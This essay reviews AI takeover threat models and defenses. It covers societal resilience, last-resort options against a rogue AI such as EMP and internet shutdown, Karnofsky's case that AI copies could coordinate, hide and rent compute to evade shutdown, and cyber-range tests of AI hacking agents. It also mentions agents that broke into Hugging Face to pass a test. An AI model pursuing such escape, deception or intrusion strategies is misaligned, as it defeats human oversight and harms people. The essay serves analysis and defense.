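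So the scores may have measured something useful, but they poorly predicted which countries would do well. This is probably partly because the index recorded whether a country had plans and laboratories, which does not show whether its leaders would act on the plans or its people would cooperate. The same doubt applies to any country or company that has a written plan for an AI emergency but has never had to use it.

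### Ukraine's power system

Unlike COVID-19, Russia is an intelligent opponent, and it has repeatedly chosen its targets in Ukraine's power system after seeing how engineers repaired the last ones. Ukraine had prepared for one emergency by accident, when it disconnected its grid from Russia's for a planned test a few hours before the invasion of February 24, 2022. It never reconnected. European operators had expected to link Ukraine to their own grid in 2023, but did so on March 16, 2022, within three weeks of the invasion.

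Russia began large-scale missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's grid in October 2022. On November 23, strikes disconnected every nuclear plant under Ukrainian control from the grid and blacked out much of the country. Engineers reconnected all the plants within two days, and by the following April Ukraine had enough power to resume exports. The attackers had concentrated on substations, where crews could repair damaged equipment or replace it from domestic stocks and foreign donations.

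In the spring of 2024, Russia shifted its attacks to the power stations themselves, which take far longer to rebuild. By June, Ukraine had lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand. It responded partly by spreading generation across more sites. Cities and companies installed small gas generators and solar panels, and in 2025 the energy company DTEK opened 200 megawatts of batteries at six sites. But small units have not replaced the large ones. The batteries could supply only about 1 percent of that peak demand, and solar panels produce little power on a January evening.

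Heating was harder to disperse because Kyiv warms most of its apartments with hot water from a few large plants. An attack on January 9, 2026, left about 6,000 apartment buildings, roughly half the city's total, without heat in freezing weather. Crews restored heat to most of them, but on January 20 another attack cut off more than 5,000 buildings, most of which had just got their heating back. The government had declared an energy emergency the week before.

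In a simple model of repeated attacks, strikes disable 10 percent of the working grid each week, and crews then restore a quarter of everything that is broken. The grid eventually settles at about 77 percent of its capacity after each round of repairs. If the attacker doubles the share it disables, the figure falls to 63 percent. If it instead halves the rate of repair by hitting crews and their depots, the figure falls to 59 percent. A large stock of spare parts helps for a while, but the long-run outcome depends on how quickly the attacker can do damage and how quickly the defenders can repair it.

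Ukraine's experience is the best available evidence that a society can keep working for years under deliberate attack without foreseeing each strike, but it is weaker evidence about AI takeover. Russia's missiles were expensive and took time to build, so engineers had weeks between major attacks, and Ukraine's neighbors sent electricity, equipment and air defenses. If an AI attacked every country at once, there would be no unattacked country to send help. Ukraine's engineers could also usually trust the computers and colleagues they worked with.

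### Last resorts against a rogue AI

Repair can't end an attack while the attacker is still active. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many of them and can't be shut off at a single point. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways the United States might respond, alone and at short notice, to an AI that had spread around the world and threatened the country's government and people.

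One response plan is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal walls weakens it tenfold. The pulse would also wreck the power grids that people need, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

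Another option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organizations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If all of them stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The United States could instead try to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that carry traffic, but most of these companies are probably based elsewhere. Physically disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. Any of these measures could cripple hospitals, banks and factories. They would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from infected computers, without using the internet to coordinate.

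The last option is to release other software against the rogue AI. Some programs could copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the AI needs, while others could hunt for the AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options and would do less damage. They could also use whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But they don't exist yet, and a program that could defeat a rogue AI might itself escape control.

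Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so preventing such a crisis is imperative, and countries should plan and coordinate before one occurs. His pessimism applies only to a narrow set of options, because he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, and anything that needed lengthy negotiation. If governments had agreed in advance who would disconnect what, many local shutdowns might achieve more than one global action, with less damage.

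*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how a response plan might contain a rogue AI by restricting the data centers, networks, power, factories and robots it depends on. The defenders would then have to eliminate the AI before lifting the restrictions, because hidden copies could otherwise start again. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt a stock market during a crash, for accidents, which usually stop once the systems involved are separated. For deliberate attacks, he recommends a series of increasingly severe measures that people authorize one at a time, because an intelligent opponent will adapt.

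He also explains how resilience can make an early response more likely. Suppose a takeover would do 1,000 units of harm, and a shutdown would certainly prevent it but do 100 units of harm itself. Leaders should order the shutdown once they think the chance of a takeover is above 10 percent. If stocks of food and medicine and independent power supplies cut the harm of a shutdown to 10 units, that threshold falls to 1 percent. Leaders would then act earlier in the race, when each day matters most. An AI that knew this might also be less willing to attempt a takeover, because it would be less certain of succeeding, although this assumes that it calculates its chances accurately.

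Defenders may need to know less to stop an attack on their own systems than to respond abroad. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants playing senior American officials faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to establish who was responsible so that they could shape the international response. Hugging Face cut off its attackers in July 2026 before it knew whose they were.

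### Resilience as the main policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They argue that nobody can give meaningful probabilities for AI catastrophes. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can calculate the odds from the rules, but neither method works for AI. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. This is close to the reasoning behind robust decision making.

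Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. They expect three of them to help whatever happens with AI:

- protecting democratic foundations such as a free press;
- building technical expertise in government and funding research on risks;
- setting up early warnings, defenses against known dangers and protection for whistleblowers.

The remaining group of policies includes releasing AI models openly, making AI widely available to defenders, and having several regulators instead of one. The paper admits that these policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommends pursuing them cautiously while being ready to change course.

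They mainly argue against nonproliferation, the policy of restricting powerful AI to a few organizations. They say it would be very hard to enforce as models get cheaper to train, and a single leak could defeat it. They add that it would leave many products relying on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. Hugging Face's use of a freely available model to investigate its attackers supports part of this argument. But an attacker can use the same model, and nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it.

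*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects to the comparison with electricity. It argues that earlier technologies gave people better tools, whereas AI could replace the thinking behind the tools, so a slow start would not show that the change will be ordinary. It adds that even if every past prediction of sudden change was wrong, the next one could still be right. Yet it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for a different reason. If AI is unusually dangerous, it is even more important not to slow down the defenders.

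So people disagree less about most resilience policies than about how far to rely on them. Resilience could reasonably take priority over restrictions if AI disasters come one at a time and stay small enough to repair, because society can then learn from each one. But if the first serious failure could be permanent, society can't rely on learning from it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) takes a middle position. It criticizes AI companies' safety policies for assuming that prevention will succeed, and says that a society without resilience has nothing to fall back on if it doesn't. But it also holds that spending on prevention brings the greater expected benefit when the danger is existential.

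Some people who fear an AI takeover also want to strengthen society's defenses. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* notes that if people could stop a superintelligence while it was trying to do harm, they would be protected both from an AI with its own goals and from a hostile state or a company that used an obedient AI to seize power. Making AI obedient would not prevent that second kind of attack. This is a large benefit, but nobody has shown that people could stop a superintelligence.

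### How much resilience is there?

The most thorough survey so far, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), found little evidence either way. It describes four kinds of measure, which help a system resist an attack, absorb it, recover from it, and adapt afterward. For a cyberattack, these include requiring a second proof of identity at login, isolating infected machines while backups keep running, restoring data from offline copies, and reporting the incident so that others can adapt. The report calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not, and hardly anyone has measured how well most of these defenses work against AI.

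Recovery in one place can also depend on recovery in another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from reaching work. An organization that tests only its own recovery plan would miss this kind of problem.

Resilience is underfunded partly because its benefits go to everyone, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. Generous and colleagues add that governments have long been reluctant to spend on protection against threats that may never appear. Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money will support. By comparison, Bengio and colleagues report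 that private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, and that the companies behind one data center project, Stargate, have pledged $500 billion over four years.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives governments a more self-interested reason to pay for resilience, which it treats as a core part of competing in AI. A country that could switch off a faulty system for a week without serious harm could use AI more widely than one that could not. But it would keep that advantage only if it maintained the manual controls, spare equipment and trained staff needed to get through that week, and competition encourages companies to cut spending on these.

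## What happens when the attacker is faster and more capable?

A country can keep its manual controls in working order and still lose to an attacker that acts before anybody reaches them. Strategies that need little prediction deprive a more capable attacker of one advantage, better forecasting. For example, no thief can outguess a guard who flips a coin to choose between two buildings. But a thief can succeed every night without predicting anything if they are fast enough to check one building, leave if the guard is there, and rob the other before the guard can follow. These strategies therefore help the weaker side more when the attacker's advantage is foresight than when it is something else, such as speed, numbers or invention.

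### Long-range planners against people with AI tools

Barak and Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that people who imagine a battle between AI and humanity usually compare the wrong opponents, because people will have AI tools of their own. They say the contest would be between AI systems with long-term goals and people who use AI systems with short-term goals. A short-term goal, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, results in a product that somebody can judge by itself. Nobody can confidently judge a strategy for a long-term goal, such as making a company dominant over ten years, until it has played out. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company that consists entirely of AI.

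People would lose control only if long-term systems were much more useful than short-term ones in several important fields. Otherwise people could keep up without them. Barak and Edelman doubt that the difference would be so large, because skill adds less the further ahead anyone looks, as in weather forecasting, until the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule. They claim only that an AI would have a smaller edge in long-range planning than in engineering.

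They support this with the average scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged 7.4 and chief executives of large companies averaged 6.7, although the executives earned three times as much. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1 percent. This is weak evidence about AI, because we can't tell from differences among people how much a far larger advantage would help. Chief executives of large companies also scored higher than those of small ones, who averaged 5.8, so ability may help leaders somewhat.

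Chess is a less comforting precedent, as Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could consistently beat a program playing alone. Nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. The comparison may be unfair, because chess rewards deep calculation much more than running a country does, but some parts of a takeover would also reward it. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking and at least some kinds of scientific discovery, which they class as engineers' work.

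This is the main difficulty for Barak and Edelman's argument, because a takeover might consist mostly of engineers' work. An AI could win with a strategy that any general would understand, such as gathering computing power, avoiding notice and building better weapons, if it did each of these things extremely well. One reader adds that an AI has to find only one long-range strategy that gives it an advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to rule them all out. They claim only that such an advantage is unlikely, so this objection doesn't refute them, but their conclusion still leaves open the possibility that such a strategy exists.

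Barak and Edelman can answer that people would have excellent AI engineers too. That requires tools that are about as good as the attacker's and stay loyal. They are optimistic about both. They think researchers may be able to extract the useful parts of a system with long-term goals without keeping those goals. They also think a system trained on short tasks is unlikely to develop a long-term goal unless it is connected with those tasks. But a system with a short-term goal can still do harm, as when agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 just to pass a test.

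### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could win without being better planners than people, or more intelligent in any other way. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so by his estimate, a company that had just trained one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each. The estimate relies on uncertain forecasts of how much computing power such a system would need.

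Having more AI systems helps in nearly every possible future, so this route requires very little prediction. Karnofsky expects the systems to behave well while people deploy more and more of them, and to attack together once they have a real chance, as rebels do in a civil war. If people tried to switch off the computers running them, he says, the systems could persuade or pay human allies to rent computers for them, or make a company's machines appear to be doing their normal work.

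Another objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so their systems would balance each other. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the systems coordinated against people, because only the total strength on each side would matter. A simple count shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose there are five billion working-age people and N AI systems, each as useful in a conflict as one person. If a share f of the systems joins the attack and the rest help people, the two sides are equal when

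f = (5 billion + N) / 2N

The attackers would need all of the AI systems if there were five billion, 75 percent if there were ten billion, and 52.5 percent if there were a hundred billion. As the AI population grows, the number of people matters less, and the result depends almost entirely on which side the AI systems take.

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems coordinate against people, and he says the danger is greatest if the systems people rely on for help join in. Barak and Edelman assume that the AI systems people use remain tools. The two essays disagree less about the value of planning than about the loyalty of the defenders' AI. If most systems were loyal, their numbers would help people. But copies of one model would not choose sides independently, so if three models were equally common and one turned against people, a third of all systems would change sides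 together. The side with more systems might also lose to a surprise attack by far fewer.

### Speed and cheap failure

Speed also helps a side that has no foresight. Suppose somebody publishes a flaw in widely used software. On average, an attacker takes 30 days to turn it into a working attack, and a defender takes 15 days to install a fix. If each side's chance of finishing stays constant over time, the attacker finishes first with probability 15/(30 + 15), or 33 percent.

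| Situation | Attacker's average | Defender's average | Attacker finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 30 days | 15 days | 33% |
| AI makes the attacker ten times faster | 3 days | 15 days | 83% |
| AI makes both sides ten times faster | 3 days | 1.5 days | 33% |
| AI speeds up only a third of the defender's work | 3 days | 10.5 days | 78% |

In the last row, people spend ten of the defender's 15 days testing and approving the fix. AI cuts the other five days to half a day but doesn't make the people any faster. Barak and Edelman want AI to advise human leaders who make the final decisions, which causes this kind of delay. Defenders can reduce it by approving some responses in advance.

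An attacker that can run many copies of itself also doesn't need to be very skilled. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that cyberattackers can tolerate repeated failure if each attempt costs little. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will break into about ten of 10,000 targets. They recommend that defenders train their own hacking agents inside closed test networks and pass on what those agents learn to defense-only agents.

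The attackers they have in mind want money and lose almost nothing when they fail. An AI seeking dominance would usually risk more, so being able to fail with little loss would help it most while its activity still looked like ordinary crime, such as stealing money or computing power.

Invention can favor the side that has less to distribute. An attacker can use a new weapon as soon as one copy works, but defenders have to get a new vaccine to most of the population. Defenders have a better chance in software, because they can copy a fix to millions of machines at almost no cost, although the owners still have to install it.

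### Would people trust defensive AI, and would the law allow it?

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that friendly AI systems could protect the world from hostile ones. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Byrnes thinks attackers may have an inherent advantage, people may not trust friendly systems enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. He doesn't expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or resilience to solve these problems. The options he thinks might work are extreme:

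- preventing anyone from building AGI, by force if necessary;
- relying on friendly systems that people could not correct;
- building an enormous defense system after an AGI catastrophe.

He considers governments and developers unlikely to adopt any of them.

Trusting a defensive AI is difficult because the defenders may have to act before they understand why. Suppose the AI tells a government to shut down half the country's data centers within an hour. If officials always obey such advice, the AI already has much of the power they are trying to keep. If they check it first, they may miss the deadline. Barak and Edelman's partial answer is that checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. An AI that reports a software flaw can show people a working attack. It would have more trouble showing that another company's AI is secretly planning a takeover.

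The doubt about whether defenders have enough resources seems weaker, at least at first, because companies and governments own the large data centers. But they may be unwilling to use those resources for defense, or may disagree about who should pay.

Legal limits also handicap defenders. otto.barten and Martin worry that a law-abiding AI would face an opponent free to break the law. They also point out that the owner of a dangerous AI may not want anyone to stop it, perhaps because the owner believes it would run the world better or doesn't believe it is dangerous. A defensive AI would then need legal authority to act against the owner's wishes. A secret service might act without that authority, but another country might retaliate if it discovered the operation.

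They also consider giving a defensive AI the powers of a state. It would have few legal limits, but people would have to trust it completely. An AI that broke the law to protect people might provoke such strong opposition that it would have to seize power itself to continue, which is what the defenders wanted to prevent.

Governments can let defenders act on other people's computers, either under existing law or by changing it. In April 2021, a court allowed the FBI to delete hackers' hidden access programs from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners first. But this came about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws that the hackers had used, which would be far too slow against an AI that could spread in days. A law that authorized specific emergency measures in advance would allow a faster response, though officials could abuse it.

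Seth Herd, commenting on the essay by otto.barten and Martin, calls these defenses a stopgap that provides "months to years of improved safety". He thinks they could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that invents and plans far better than people. In the long run, he expects that only preventing the spread of such systems, or a takeover by somebody benevolent, would be enough. Defenses might keep improving if defenders had trustworthy systems as capable as the attacker's, but nobody knows whether they will. Even on Herd's view, a few years could be very valuable if people used them to make AI more reliable or to agree on limits.

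### AI agents on both sides

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI is better at attack or defense in 23 matches between two teams of AI agents. The teams had identical computers with security flaws. For 15 minutes, one agent on each team defended its own computer while another attacked the opponent's. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.

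Of the 46 defending agents, 25 (54.3 percent) fixed at least one flaw. Of the 46 attacking agents, 13 (28.3 percent) broke in. A gap this large would be unlikely if the true rates were equal (p = 0.0193). But fixing a flaw is of limited use if the fix breaks the service or another flaw remains.

| What counts as success | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Attacker breaks in | 28.3% |
| Defender fixes at least one flaw | 54.3% |
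| Defender also keeps every service running | 23.9% |
| Defender also keeps every intruder out | 15.2% |

Neither of the two stricter defensive rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent. Balassone and colleagues describe this result as near parity, but there were too few matches to establish that the sides are equal. On the strictest measure, the data are compatible with anything from a defender lead of about 4 percentage points to an attacker lead of about 30.

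Another measure makes the defender look better. Only 13 attackers got in, so 33 of the 46 computers, or 72 percent, remained free of intruders. Many of these don't count as defensive successes because the defender fixed nothing or interrupted a service. A company that mainly wants to avoid break-ins might reasonably count them, but a researcher measuring the defender's skill would not, because an attacker can fail through incompetence rather than because of anything the defender did.

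Several features of the test favored the defenders. They had full control of their computers from the start, while attackers had only an address. Fifteen minutes was too short for many attacks, and only one attacker gained full control of a machine. But some defenders damaged healthy settings while trying to fix flaws. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. The two lead authors worked for Alias Robotics, the company behind the software that ran the agents.

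Other tests support parts of the result. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), matches between different models again produced little successful hacking, and 40 to 50 percent ended in ties. *BountyBench* (2025) reports that 34 fixes written by Claude 3.7 blocked the intended attack, but only 24 also left the software working as required. This is good evidence for judging defenders by the stricter measures. All these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the success rates are probably out of date for both sides.

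### Attacks on simulated company networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested newer models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that AISI thinks a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. By May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), a newer version of Mythos had also solved Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

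On December 1, AISI announced results from Zero Energy, a harder range with strong security controls and no route that its builders left open on purpose. The models had to take administrative control of the computers in a company's research department. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed.

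| Range and date in 2026 | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones, May | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones, May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Cooling Tower, May | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automatic protection only |
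| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run | Automatic protection only |

AISI acknowledged that the networks in the spring tests had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the models were not penalized for setting off alerts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported in May that AISI was building tests with active defenses. Zero Energy had some defenses. Its software watched individual machines for signs of attack, but it had no security team, and no person or AI responded to what the software found.

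Other conditions also made the attack easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects passwords. A mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Yet the network may have been more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and says it spent five months building a test that a model solved at the first attempt.

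GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to its fastest run. A million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 attacks at $168 each.

The test times can be used to estimate roughly how much a security team could add to the defense. If responders have an independent 10 percent chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out, an attack that takes 42.6 hours escapes them about 1 percent of the time, one that takes 15.4 hours about 20 percent, and one that takes five hours about 59 percent. The faster model is much more dangerous, although it predicts nothing more about the responders. An attacker that tried to stay hidden would probably work more slowly, so the test times are not a reliable guide to attacks on a monitored network.

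The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helped review the network's design, says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. The agency also says the result provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The result doesn't contradict Barak and Edelman, who expected AI to excel at this kind of technical work, but it makes their argument depend more heavily on the defenders having equally good tools.

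### How long is the defenders' head start?

Defenders now have less time to fix flaws. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites an analysis of 3,549 cases in which attackers' tools appeared for a known flaw. The median delay between the announcement of the flaw and a working attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 in 2021, about five in 2023 and zero in 2025. The share of attacks ready by the day of the announcement rose from 19 to 54 percent. In those cases, even a company that installed every fix that day could have been too late.

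AI can't explain the whole decline, since much of it came before AI agents could hack well. Part of it may be a statistical illusion. If the analysis groups flaws by the year they were announced, the 2025 group can't yet include attacks that will take two years to appear. The figures also leave out flaws that nobody ever exploits. Even so, the figures are a good reason to limit what an intruder can reach rather than rely on fixes alone.

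AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that Anthropic said Mythos was too powerful for general release. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that in May OpenAI released a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 in a limited preview for security professionals only. Defenders with early access can search their own software for flaws before attackers have an equally good model, and they don't need to know which flaw an attacker would have chosen.

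The head start doesn't last long. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an AISI comparison between restricted models and models that anyone can download. The downloadable models, whose safeguards anyone can remove, were six to ten months behind at hacking for most of 2025 but only four to seven months behind by mid-2026. Early access also does nothing against an AI that escapes from its developer, because that AI may be more capable than any model the developer has released.

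### Organizations that adopt defenses slowly

A few months' warning is enough only for organizations that act on it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install fixes late. A British government survey found that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and that 40 percent required a second proof of identity at login. The NCSC now advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours.

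In March 2017, the American credit agency Equifax learned of a serious software flaw and promptly began installing the fix, but missed one old web application. In May, attackers broke in through that application and stole records on roughly 148 million Americans. Equifax took about eleven weeks to notice the break-in. Years earlier, an audit had found eight weaknesses in how the company installed fixes, and they had not been corrected. Equifax already knew about both the flaw and its own poor procedures, so it did not need a better forecast to prevent the breach.

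Many badly protected organizations have escaped attack because skilled hackers are scarce and have better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove this protection by reducing the resources each additional attack requires. They also discuss a 2019 result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later.

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with some probability. The attacker can get in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed.

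| Attacker's chance of finding each flaw | Attacker has a way in if the defender searches equally well | Attacker has a way in if the defender still finds only 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 61% | Over 99.99% |
| 99% | 9% | Over 99.99% |

When both sides search poorly, better tools mostly help the attacker find flaws the defender has missed, but once both search very well, the defender has already found nearly every flaw. Better AI could therefore make a company that keeps up with attackers less safe for a while and then much safer, whereas a company that doesn't keep up only becomes less safe. The model optimistically assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds and that nobody adds new ones.

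Slow organizations also endanger others. An AI could leave the best-defended companies alone at first and collect money, passwords and computing power from the rest. Governments could reduce this risk without predicting which organization an attacker would choose, for example by requiring suppliers to install urgent fixes automatically. Suppliers would need to test each fix and be able to reverse it quickly to avoid another failure like CrowdStrike's in 2024.

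### From computer networks to a struggle for dominance

The struggle for dominance that people fear might pit a superior attacker against people who have weaker AI tools but actively resist. Neither kind of cyber test reproduces this. In the matches, attackers and defenders used the same model, and on the ranges, very capable attackers faced defenses that didn't adapt.

Mayoral-Vilches reports evidence closer to this case. In one set of trials, AI defenders held attackers to success rates between 0 and 55 percent, depending on the setup. A small model that a company could run on its own computers defended about as well as one of the most advanced models. If independent researchers confirmed this, it would mean that defenders don't always have to match the attacker's ability. Defenders already control the machines, and shutting out an intruder may take less skill than finding a way in. But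 Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, and the paper promotes this kind of defense.

All these tests also assume that the defensive AI is loyal, and Karnofsky's argument depends on that loyalty. A break-in is only a small part of a takeover. A model that recovers an administrator's password on a simulated network doesn't have to run factories, persuade an army to obey it, or keep control after people notice. In the physical world, defenders can disconnect machines by hand, but they can't repair a power station or protect a population from disease by copying a file.

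The cyber results apply best to the period when an attacker is gathering resources. An AI that could break into thousands of poorly protected companies might get enough computers to run millions of copies of itself, which would give it some of the strength in numbers that Karnofsky describes. Each company could still take its computers back by switching them off, if someone there noticed what they were running.
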